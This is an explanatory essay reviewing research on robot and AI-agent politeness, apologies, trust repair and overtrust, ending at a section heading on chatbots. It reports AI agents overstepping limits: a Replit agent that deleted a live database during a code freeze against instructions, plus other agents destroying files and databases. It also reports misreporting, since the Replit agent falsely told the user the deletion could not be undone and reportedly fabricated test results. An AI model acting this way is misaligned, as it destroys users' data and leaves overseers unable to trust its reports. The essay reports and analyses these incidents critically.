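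Politeness did not significantly help either robot on that comparison. The polite arm's median trust was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (z = 1.71, p = 0.52). Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have raised expectations that the errors then disappointed, though they did not measure expectations.

A simpler explanation for any extra annoyance is that the polite arm made a more obvious and arguably ruder error. It invited the student to choose a colour and then brought a different one, while the strict arm only brought the cubes in an inconvenient order. When asked which version of the arm had been *least* polite, 43% of the students picked the one that greeted them, offered choices and got the cubes wrong, evidently because they thought it rude to ask what someone wants and then ignore the answer.

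When the wheeled robot worked correctly, students rated the polite version higher, significantly for enjoyment and satisfaction and marginally for trust (p = 0.052). But the polite version also let students control where the robot went, and several of them mentioned control when they described the differences. The experiment can't separate the effect of courteous wording from the effect of having control.

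### Hedges and other polite forms

Experiments that vary the wording of advice suggest people notice and like some kinds of politeness, but this does not mean they find the advice more reliable. In *How a Robot Should Give Advice* (2013), Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler showed people videos of human and robot helpers. Some helpers softened their advice with hedges such as "maybe" or with conversational words such as "like". Viewers found these helpers more considerate and likeable, and less controlling, than helpers who gave the same advice bluntly.

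Unlike most forms of politeness, hedging can also carry information. "Maybe this file is safe to delete" is useful if the agent hedges only when it has reason for doubt. If it hedges everything out of courtesy, the user can't tell which deletions need checking, and might even mistake the constant hedging for careful judgement.

In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied how robots should respond to improper commands. People expected a robot to adjust its politeness to the situation, but they thought direct, formal wording was more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal wording. A chatty hint may therefore be a poor way for an agent to refuse a command, since it is less welcome and easier to miss.

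### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same name for different behaviour. In the flight simulator, bad etiquette took up the operator's attention during a demanding task, so good etiquette could free that attention. In the Clemson experiment, the rude message arrived after students had already given their answer, so good etiquette could not help them in the same way.

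The researchers also measured different outcomes. Someone may dislike a system and still do good work with it. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which people exercised harder when a humanoid robot made rude remarks, although they did not like the robot. All the students in Kumar and colleagues' own experiments also completed their tasks, even with robots they rated very poorly. A low rating after an error is evidence that someone noticed it and minded, but it doesn't show that they would catch the next one.

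The students' training may also have mattered. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, but engineers who have worked with robots in class may judge a robot mainly by whether it does its job. This would fit the financial-advice study by Reani and colleagues, where a more human-like adviser seemed riskier mainly to people who thought they knew a lot about finance. But it would not explain why the same kind of student reacted so differently to the two robots.

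The difference between the two robots might come from how easily students could see the errors. The arm put the wrong cube down right in front of the student. The wheeled robot was out of sight, and even when it visited the rooms in the wrong order, the student still collected all three letters. Errors had no detectable effect on trust in the strict wheeled robot (z = −0.16, p = 1.0), but they halved the median trust rating for the strict arm. The students may not have noticed the wheeled robot's errors, or they may have noticed and not cared.

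The polite wheeled robot is an exception. Students trusted it significantly less when it made errors than when it worked correctly (z = 4.04, p = 0.0003). They had pressed a button for one room and watched the robot go to another. Because the robot had offered them a choice, they could check its behaviour against what they had chosen, so in this case deference made a failure easier to see.

### Rare and hidden failures

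None of these experiments involved a modern AI agent, but one can infer from them that politeness can mislead people most when failures are rare or hidden, because people then have little besides the agent's manner to judge it by.

In the Clemson experiment, a block of fifty trials would contain about ten wrong suggestions from the better aid and twenty from the worse one, and the system told students after every trial whether their choice had been right. Anyone paying attention could learn roughly how good the aid was, whatever its manners. Now suppose that one coding agent causes damage with 1% of its commands and another with 2%. If each command carries the same independent risk, the chance of seeing no damage in fifty commands is

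0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% for the first agent, and

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% for the second.

Either agent is therefore quite likely to run fifty commands without incident, so a clean run is only weak evidence about which one the user has, even though one is twice as dangerous as the other. A user who initially underestimates the risk because the agent seems pleasant could reasonably keep that estimate for a long time.

Hidden failures cause a similar problem even when they are common. A deleted backup, for example, may go unnoticed until someone needs it. If an agent causes damage with 10% of its commands but its user notices only one case in ten, the agent will appear to cause damage with only 1%. More experience with such an agent could make the user more confident without making their estimate of its risk more accurate.

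The evidence for the inference is indirect, and some of it counts against the inference. The wheeled robot's errors were harder to see than the arm's, but politeness did not significantly raise trust in the wheeled robot when it made errors (z = 1.51, p = 0.67). This result tests the inference only partly, because the polite version's errors were the conspicuous kind. People who can't see an agent's failures may also ignore its manner and judge it by something else, such as the developer's reputation or what colleagues tell them.

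If the inference is right, the content of a courteous request matters more than its tone. An agent that asks "Shall I delete these three files?" and lists them lets its user check later whether it deleted any others. "I'll just tidy up a little, if that's all right with you" is at least as polite, but almost any action the agent took would be consistent with it.

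## What an apology does after a failure

Polite systems usually apologise when something goes wrong. In the experiments on politeness described so far, apologies were only one part of a pleasant manner. Other researchers have tested apologies separately as a form of trust repair, which is anything a system says or does to win back trust after a failure.

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) lists several parts an apology can have: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that it won't happen again and a request for forgiveness. A coding agent that has deleted the wrong folder might write, "I'm so sorry. I misread the path, and that was my mistake. I can restore the folder from last night's backup, and I'll check every path in future."

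Some parts of the apology are more useful than others to someone judging the agent's risk. The user can compare the explanation with the record of commands and find out whether the backup exists, but the regret gives them nothing to check. The promise would matter most, but only if something makes the agent keep it.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

The effect of an apology may depend on the kind of failure. In a failure of competence, someone lacks the skill or knowledge to do what they should. In a failure of integrity, they break a principle the other person expected them to follow.

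*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati) describes a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested this distinction with people. Participants played hiring managers and watched an interview with an accountant who had allegedly filed a client's taxes wrongly. The alleged reason was either ignorance of the tax code or deliberate wrongdoing, and the accountant either apologised or denied the charge. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the alleged reason was ignorance, but more after a denial when it was deliberate wrongdoing.

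The usual explanation is that people weigh good and bad evidence differently when judging competence and honesty. A mathematician who has solved a hard problem doesn't lose much credit for a slip in addition, so admitting a lapse of competence does little damage. But a student who cheats once looks dishonest however many exams they took honestly. Apologising for cheating confirms it, while denying it leaves some doubt. If the denial turns out to be a lie, though, people trust the student even less than they would have after an apology.

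Sebo and colleagues made a similar comparison by having 82 people each play ten rounds of a shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Players occasionally received a power-up, which they could use to score extra points or to freeze their opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Echo promised not to freeze the participant's ship, then froze it in the third round. It immediately exclaimed either that it had hit the wrong button, which suggested a failure of competence, or "Yes! You're immobilized!", which suggested a failure of integrity. After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button.

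Participants received a power-up of their own in the next round. The table gives the proportion who used it to freeze Echo.

| What Echo exclaimed | Echo apologised | Echo denied it |
|---|---|---|
| It had hit the wrong button | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| It was pleased | 30.0% | 60.0% |

In both cases, fewer people retaliated after an apology than after a denial, although the theory predicts that denial works better for a failure of integrity. The trust questionnaire at the end fitted the theory a little better. When Echo had blamed the wrong button, people rated it 3.54 on a seven-point scale if it apologised and 2.73 if it denied the act. When it had gloated, denial scored slightly higher than apology, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had no group in which Echo stayed silent, so it can't show whether an apology restored any trust.

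Echo was programmed to do the same thing in every group, and only its words made the act look like a slip or a betrayal. When it gloated, 45.0% of people retaliated at the first opportunity, compared with 21.4% when it said it had pressed the wrong button. An agent that describes all its failures as slips could benefit in the same way, even when the description is false. Sebo and colleagues warn that presenting one kind of failure as the other may mislead people about a robot's abilities and intentions.

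*Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* gives more recent evidence that the reason given for a failure affects how well trust recovers. In this 2025 experiment, a human or robot partner let the participant run into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the researchers measured. Explaining it as a choice repaired perceived ability but not perceived goodwill or integrity. Participants responded to the robot and the human in the same way.

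A coding agent that changes files it was told to leave alone may have lost track of the instruction, or it may have followed the instruction only until it interfered with the task. These faults call for different precautions, but it is often hard to tell which one occurred, and an apology is poor evidence. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviewed 52 studies and found that nearly all the failures examined were technical, so research on robots offers limited help. A later experiment, *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), compared the two kinds of failure and found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology after both.

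### Three wrong boxes

In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert had 100 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes in a simulated warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number against the one on a monitor before approving the box. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each error, the robot apologized ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), denied the error, explained it, made a promise or stayed silent, depending on the participant's group.

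The robot's response had no significant overall effect on how far trust fell after the first error (p = 0.063), the second (p = 0.30) or the third (p = 0.77). With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Promises worked better for people who already liked the idea of working with robots, but only after the second error.

Esterwood and Robert (2023) ran a larger version with 400 people, described in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*. They compared apologies, denials, promises and silence, and added a robot that made no errors. Before the task, they asked participants how capable they thought the robot was of conscious experience, including emotions such as regret and sensations such as pain.

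People who attributed more experience to the robot kept more of their trust when it apologised. Each extra point of attributed experience was associated with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, 0.32 after a denial and about zero after a promise. When the robot stayed silent, the figure was 0.15, which was not distinguishable from zero. Only the figure for apologies differed significantly from the one for silence. An apology seems to help mainly when people believe the robot can feel sorry.

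This suggests that a friendly persona could make an apology after a failure more persuasive. Esterwood and Robert cite research in which people thought a robot was more capable of experience when it acted friendly. But their own study measured people's beliefs about the robot and did not vary its persona. People who see feelings in a warehouse robot may also be more forgiving for other reasons.

The robot picked the wrong box three times in ten whether or not it apologised, so any trust an apology preserved did not reflect better reliability. That trust wasn't necessarily excessive, since people might otherwise have overreacted to the errors. But Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective apology from a robot that cannot improve may lead people to trust it when they should not.

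### Apologising just before the next decision

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, measured what people did after an apology as well as what they said. In their simulation, a robot led each participant through an office to a meeting room. A fire alarm then sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out, either by following the robot to an unmarked exit or by following signs to another exit about as far away. During the emergency, 71% of participants followed the robot if it had led them straight to the meeting room, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour through another room.

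In other groups, the robot took the detour and displayed a message. An apology or a promise immediately after the detour did not significantly increase the number of people who later followed the robot. When the robot instead displayed the same apology during the emergency, or promised to be a better guide "this time", about as many people followed it as followed the robot that had made no detour. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so drawing attention to the robot was probably not enough.

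The evidence on timing is less firm for apologies than for promises. Late promises worked significantly better than early ones (p = 0.003), but the difference between late and early apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). Each message group had 25 to 41 people after Robinette and colleagues excluded those who couldn't identify the message. A follow-up, *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, also found that later repair worked better, but without an emergency, people's choices resembled random choices.

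The robot could also regain people's trust by displaying "This exit is closer." The exit was not noticeably closer, but participants did not try to check. The message did them no harm because the robot's exit was real. A coding agent's request for permission is similar in that the user must make a decision, often quickly. If these results apply to agents, an apology for the last mistake would be most persuasive when it accompanies the next request, which is also when the user most needs to examine the proposed action.

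### A robot that drops an egg

*Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) found that people may prefer an apologetic robot to a more efficient one. In the experiment, 21 people made an imaginary omelette with a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Each person tried three versions of the robot. The first was silent and made no mistakes, the second was silent and dropped an egg, and the third dropped an egg but could talk. After dropping the egg, the third apologised, looked sad and said it would try a different way of handing over the next one.

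Fifteen people said robot C, which apologised for its mistake, should get a job as a kitchen assistant. Six chose robot A, which made no mistake, and none chose robot B. Most chose C even though working with it took about 50% longer. On a five-point scale, the average trust ratings were 2.66 for C, 2.57 for A and 2.00 for B. The difference between C and A was not significant, so people trusted them about equally.

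C had other advantages besides its apology. It asked whether people were ready for each egg, and some said that this stopped them wondering what would happen next. Its warning about the new method was also useful. These advantages may help explain why the result differs from that of Kumar and colleagues, who found no significant benefit from politeness when a robot arm brought the wrong cubes.

C also asked at the end whether it had got the job, which made several people uncomfortable. One woman told it yes but then chose A on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. If users feel similarly reluctant to criticise an apologetic agent, their feedback to it will be kinder than their real opinion, and developers who rely on that feedback may underestimate its faults.

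### Repairs that fail

Apologies have failed in experiments about as often as they have worked. In their review of earlier robot studies, Esterwood and Robert counted three in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. In a seventh study, by Cameron and colleagues, an apology lowered people's opinion of the robot's performance.

Kox and colleagues tested a drone's apology on civilians and military participants. Participants watched videos of a house search in which the drone wrongly reported that the way ahead was clear. For half of them, the drone then blamed a faulty sensor and said, "I am sorry this put you in danger." Among 64 civilians, trust recovered by 0.80 points on a six-point scale with the apology and by 0.34 without it. Among 65 military participants, the apology made no significant difference. Some explained that soldiers might say "I was wrong" but would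 not usually say "I am sorry".

The drone sometimes stated how certain it was, such as 70% for the advice that turned out to be wrong. Civilians lost less trust after the error when they had heard this figure. Unlike an apology, a statement of uncertainty comes before the error, so it can help the user take precautions if the percentages are accurate.

The most comprehensive evidence is a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that attempts to repair trust had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best. The effect could be larger for some people or at some moments, but the average result makes it unlikely that a simple "sorry" usually restores trust in a robot.

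In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that tried to repair trust with a promise, then broke the promise, lost more trust than one that gave a general apology. This is reassuring because it suggests that people pay attention to what a robot does.

Researchers also disagree about who should take the blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which explanations that blamed outside factors repaired trust best. But *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which accepting full responsibility worked better after a failure of competence. In the paper's own experiment, an empathetic apology improved the customer's experience when a shop robot lacked the function to handle a return. The experiment measured people's impressions of the robot, but not how often they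 expected it to fail.

### Apologies from chatbots

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which a social chatbot called Drew gave people false information. Either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot then corrected the error. All three corrected people's beliefs equally well, but Drew kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. In that case, people treated the error as an honest mistake based on incomplete information, although some did not fully regain their earlier trust.

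Drew's correction expressed regret, but it also replaced a false statement with a true one. A chatbot that regularly notices its own errors deserves more trust than one that never does. But the researchers had arranged both the error and the correction, so people had no evidence that Drew would notice its next error.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of different kinds of chatbot apology, considers the objection that a chatbot can't apologise because an apology requires beliefs and intentions. We can judge risk without settling this, by checking whether agents that apologise go on to cause less damage.

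### What an apology is evidence of

An apology from a person can be evidence of better behaviour to come. Admitting fault may cost them their reputation or their bonus, and they will remember the episode the next time they face the same choice. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often people apologise when they are going to improve:

odds of improvement after an apology = odds before × P(apology if they will improve) ÷ P(apology if they won't).

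As an invented example, suppose a manager thinks a careless employee is as likely to improve as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 80% of employees who later improve apologise, and 40% of those who don't improve also apologise, an apology raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. Now suppose an agent apologises whenever a user points out a mistake. Both percentages are then 100%, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the user learns nothing from the apology about whether the agent will improve.

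Language models can produce apologies very easily, and a conversation does not change the trained model. An apology remains in the text of the current session, where it may influence what the agent does next. A later session starts without it unless the user or the software saves a note, which the agent may still fail to follow.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a Replit agent that builds software from written requests. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything.

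The agent had already apologised for earlier problems. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes an apology email that the agent wrote at Lemkin's request, which he thought contained lies or half-truths. He still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day, partly because of its writing skills, and discovered the deletion on the ninth.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that the agent said it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show him proposed changes first. It had acted without permission, as it admitted, but Lemkin had no way to check its human-sounding explanation that it had panicked.

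The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. He later tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to the software writer Jack Vanlightly. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the reported problems.

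If Lemkin had believed the agent's false technical claim, he could have lost the data permanently. The agent made that claim in the same conversation as a true confession, and a frank admission may make the rest of what an agent says seem more believable.

The company took the steps that lowered the risk. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback feature. Separating the databases limits what an agent can destroy during development, even if it repeats the mistake.

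### The agent that deleted 48,000 files

In a September 2026 case, a coding agent gave a more useful account of its own mistake. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked it to copy some files, correct the copies and test them without touching the originals. The agent had completed ten recovery tasks without trouble, and the eleventh was to rebuild a test area.

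That area contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies the junctions as the technical cause. While clearing the test area, the agent followed them to the developer's real files. It deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete.

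It then told the developer, Craig, to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The quoted words express no regret, though Fadilpašić's headline calls this an apology. The words were true, and telling Craig to stop was good advice because continuing to work on a disk can overwrite deleted files that recovery software might still find.

The message could not bring the files back. The agent had also damaged the project's repository in Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents. Reddit users advised Craig to use Git and regularly send his work elsewhere. Whether or not the agent felt remorse, a copy on another machine would have survived the deletion, and a technical barrier around the original files could have prevented it.

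### When an admission helps

Users can't repair damage they don't know about, so an agent that admits a failure promptly and accurately can reduce the harm. An agent that does this reliably is less dangerous than an equally error-prone one that hides its mistakes, and users would be right to trust it more in that respect.

But an accurate report can still come too late to prevent a loss. In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the agent said the database was gone and accepted the blame. The developer's backups restored only part of the data. In Lemkin's case, the agent said the data couldn't be recovered when it could, so users need to check an agent's account of the damage before deciding how to respond.

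After a failure, an agent helps more by describing the damage than by accepting blame. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds and then apologised. Baba Aissa (2026) writes in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who lost three months of customer data, held Cursor and the Claude Opus model responsible, among others, while many people online blamed him. An agent's apology can't settle who should have limited its access or kept better backups.

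The information in an agent's admission would be just as useful without the regret. An agent could list the command it ran, the files it affected and the backups it has found, and mark anything it has not verified. Researchers could test whether an apology adds anything by giving users identical damage reports with and without one. They could then compare how much data users recovered and how much further harm they expected from the agent.

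## What people let a harmless-looking robot do

Holding a locked door open for a robot involves a risk that rating it trustworthy on a questionnaire does not. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) studied whether people would take that risk. A robot asked passers-by to let it into two Harvard student dormitories. "Piggybacking" means following an authorised person through a secure door with their consent.

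### The robot at the dormitory door

The robot was knee-high and moved on wheels. A hidden operator drove it and chose its words from a short script. As people approached the entrance, it said "Hello! Would you let me in?" in a synthesised male voice, and it added "Please" if they ignored it. It could get in only if someone held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair users.

The students had reason to be careful. Signs at the entrances discouraged them from letting others in, and less than a week earlier they had received an email about thieves who had gotten in this way. The robot carried a camera and had no proof that it was allowed inside.

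Over several evenings in March 2016, Booth and colleagues ran 72 trials with 108 people, who arrived alone or in groups of two to five. In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to leave. In others it carried a clear box of cookies branded "Robot Grub", a fictional delivery company, and added, "I am making a delivery." The table shows how many individuals and groups let it through.

| Robot and request | People alone | Groups |
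|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Cookie robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The plain robot already asked politely, phrasing its request as a question and saying please, but 13 of the 16 people who met it alone at the entrance didn't help. Groups that heard the same request were far more likely to let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that being with others reassured people, or that group members kept their doubts to themselves.

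These rates are only rough estimates because there were so few trials. The 95% confidence interval for the share of lone passers-by who would admit the robot is about 7% to 43% for the plain robot and about 55% to 89% for the cookie robot. These ranges don't overlap, so the disguise very probably made a difference.

The comparison between entering and leaving is much less certain. Booth and colleagues expected security worries to make people more willing to let the robot out than in. They found no significant difference and concluded that individuals were "as likely" to do either. But 40% of individuals let the robot out and 19% let it in, and a test on samples of 10 and 16 could easily miss a real difference of that size.

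### A likeable robot or a legitimate one

"Everyone loved the robot when it was delivering cookies," Booth says in Harvard SEAS's *In automaton we trust*. The experiment can't show whether warmth made people lower their guard, because the cookie-delivery disguise also gave the robot a company, a reason to be at the door and a treat to deliver.

The interviews suggest that the robot's apparent legitimacy mattered more than its charm. People who met the plain robot at the entrance often called the situation "weird" and said they couldn't tell what the robot was for. Nobody who met the cookie robot gave either as a reason for their decision, and almost everyone thought it was delivering cookies. If legitimacy is the explanation, a curt delivery robot should get in about as often as a charming one, and a charming robot with no errand should usually stay outside. Booth and colleagues did not test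 either of these predictions.

The disguise also didn't raise the trust people reported. On a five-point scale, lone passers-by rated their trust in autonomous systems at 3.10 on average after meeting the plain robot at the entrance and 3.06 after meeting the cookie robot. But the question was about autonomous systems in general, so people could have trusted this robot more without changing their answer.

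The closest thing to a replication comes from Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky. *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, by Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, describes three small studies of what a hacked robot might get people to do. In one, according to Global Security Mag's *Social exposure*, the robot held a pizza box from a well-known chain, and staff readily accepted it as a delivery robot and seemed less inclined to question why it needed to enter a secure area. This again fits the legitimacy explanation.

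Friendliness plays a larger part in another of the Ghent studies, in which the robot invited people to chat. It got personal details from all but one of them, at a rate of about one a minute. These included dates of birth and the make of people's first car, which can help someone reset a password. In Kaspersky's *Social exposure*, Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, says that people tend not to consider the security risks because they assume the robot is benevolent. That is possible, but people also mention their first car in ordinary small talk without thinking about passwords. To attribute the result to friendliness, we would need to compare it with what people tell a curt robot that asks the same questions.

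### Naming the danger and helping anyway

In 15 of the dormitory trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. Seven of the eight individuals and six of the seven groups who did so let it through (87%), compared with 51% in the trials where nobody mentioned a bomb. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

If these people had the danger in mind when they opened the door, they recognised a risk and didn't act on it, which is different from underestimating it. A warning that the robot might be dangerous would give them no new information, but a guard or a second locked door could still stop the robot.

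Some people mentioned a bomb only in the interview afterwards, so they may not have thought of one until a researcher asked. Booth and colleagues also write that they asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who had refused why they did so. Asking about concerns invites people to list dangers, which could explain why helpers mentioned bombs more often.

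Mentioning a danger also doesn't show how likely someone thinks it is. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, so a student might think of a bomb, judge it extremely unlikely, perhaps correctly, and hold the door. Booth and colleagues always count letting the robot in as overtrust, however small the chance of harm. Their definition is useful for studying breaches of a security rule, but it doesn't show whether people underestimated the risk.

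People might have several reasons for helping a robot that worries them. Booth and colleagues suggest that students in a building with guards and staff may assume someone else will deal with the problem, and that people who respond to a robot as they would to a person may feel rude keeping it out. Some enjoyed the novelty, and one woman said she let the cookie robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. Another group asked the plain robot whether it had "swipe", meaning an entry card. The robot repeated its request, and they let it in.

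The point about rudeness matters for polite agents in general, because courtesy could make a request harder to refuse without making it seem safer. People would then allow more even though they perceived the same risk, and a study that measured only perceived risk would miss the effect.

### Obeying robots that have made mistakes

People can also trust a robot less and still comply with its requests about as often. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made errors. The robot then made some unusual requests, which according to Booth and colleagues included throwing away private letters and pouring orange juice into a flower pot. The errors significantly lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to have much influence on whether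 people complied.

People were less willing to follow a request if they couldn't undo the result, which suggests that they were thinking about the consequences even when they disregarded the robot's record. This caution is harder to apply to a coding agent's commands when they are hard to understand.

The best-known case of people obeying an unreliable robot comes from a fire staged in a real building. Robinette and colleagues describe the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot first led each participant to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it sometimes went into the wrong room on the way and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at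 the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide badly. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that the experiment began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded two and another two stayed in the meeting room. Counting the two who stayed, 26 of 28 followed. In a further test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

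In the earlier computer simulation, only 24% of participants followed a robot that had taken a detour. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure in the smoke and under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered, including that participants knew they weren't in real danger, wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last explanation is especially plausible because the researchers had asked participants to follow the same robot a few minutes earlier.

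The robot didn't need a warm persona for people to follow it. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and lit up with red lights during the alarm. Booth and colleagues note that several participants cited the lit-up sign as a reason for following it, so apparent legitimacy could explain this result too. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner suggests that a rescue robot may need a commanding presence to get people to leave. He also warns that researchers can't assume people in real emergencies will behave as they do in laboratory experiments.

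### An attentive robot dog

Changing a robot's tone has often made little difference to whether people comply with it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which robots were no more persuasive with a playful tone than with a factual one. But a recent experiment found a clearer effect when it varied how friendly a robot acted, without any speech.

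Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The robot was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

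The students then worked through nine visual puzzles, each after seeing the robot choose an answer. Manor and colleagues had told them the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. It gave wrong answers to five of the harder puzzles, and the researchers measured how often students copied them.

When the robot had been good at the search, its attentiveness made no significant difference. When it had been bad at it, students copied more wrong answers from the attentive robot than from the inattentive one, and about as many as from the competent robots. Attentiveness seemed to make up for poor work, contrary to what Kumar and colleagues found for politeness in their cube-fetching robot. In interviews, 68% of the students who had worked with the attentive but incompetent robot reported high trust in it. One said "it made me feel that I could count on it".

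This is the most direct evidence so far that a friendly manner can lead people to accept a robot's mistakes. However, the difference in copied answers between the two incompetent robots was only just significant (p = 0.05), and students had little to lose by getting the puzzles wrong. The attentive dog also gave students a reason to think it was capable. It danced at useful cubes and shook its head at useless ones, so it apparently knew which were which. Students could reasonably conclude that it understood the task even though it was bad at searching.

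Based on this result, Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot could use cheerful gestures to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. But the gestures wouldn't reduce the errors, which could injure someone in a warehouse.

### Small, cute and always listening

A robot can seem harmless because of its body as well as its behaviour. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic service table, either 95 or 132 centimetres tall, into a room where a student was waiting. It carried a tablet inviting the student to fill in a 300-question survey. The 44 students answered 132.9 questions on average for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one (p = 0.05). They also felt less discomfort with the short robot but did not rate it as warmer.

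Faber and colleagues suggest that people may comply with a robot partly because it seems cute. The survey only took up some of the students' time, so the result doesn't show that they would take a greater risk for a small robot. But it suggests that appearance can affect compliance without making a robot seem warmer.

Lacey and Caudwell argued in 2019 that cuteness in home robots can work as a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into doing things they did not intend. They had made much of this argument earlier in *Super cute home robots are coming*, an article in The Conversation. Cute robots look weak and in need of protection, which encourages people to treat them as part of the family and makes the owner seem in charge. But the robots have cameras, recognise family members and connect to the internet. Lacey and Caudwell cite the media scholar Luke Stark, who argues that the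 more warmly people feel about a device, the less they guard their privacy around it.

Some of this fits what people report about robots that need help. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) is a field study of passers-by who met a robot that displayed its uncertainty. Nine participants enjoyed helping it, and one of them said helping made them feel "powerful" and "superior to the robot". Ten said they trusted the robot more. But the study did not compare a cute robot with a plain one, and Lacey and Caudwell argue mainly from how home robots look and what they can do. Neither source shows that people give a cute robot more access to their data.

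The best reply is that some robots can't do their job unless people are willing to approach them. In an article in The Next Web (2018), the roboticist Brian Scassellati says his team makes educational robots cute so that children will get past their initial doubts about playing with them. The article also describes patients who, after living with a robotic weight-loss coach for two months, had named their robots and dressed them in hats and scarves, and didn't want to give them back. Some attachment may be necessary for people to use a health robot for months.

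This is a good defence of cuteness, but it doesn't answer the privacy concern. People are right to find a small robot without arms less physically threatening, because it is less able to hurt anyone, but they can't tell from its size where its recordings go. A tutoring robot has to appeal to children, but it can do that without sending video of a child's bedroom to its manufacturer.

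## Whether a warm tone changes checking, advice-taking and permissions

A chatbot has no body, so its persona depends mostly on its wording. This makes its persona easier to change on its own than a robot dog's. Researchers can make an answer friendlier without changing its facts, then observe whether people check, accept or ignore it.

### Six questions and a cheerful chatbot

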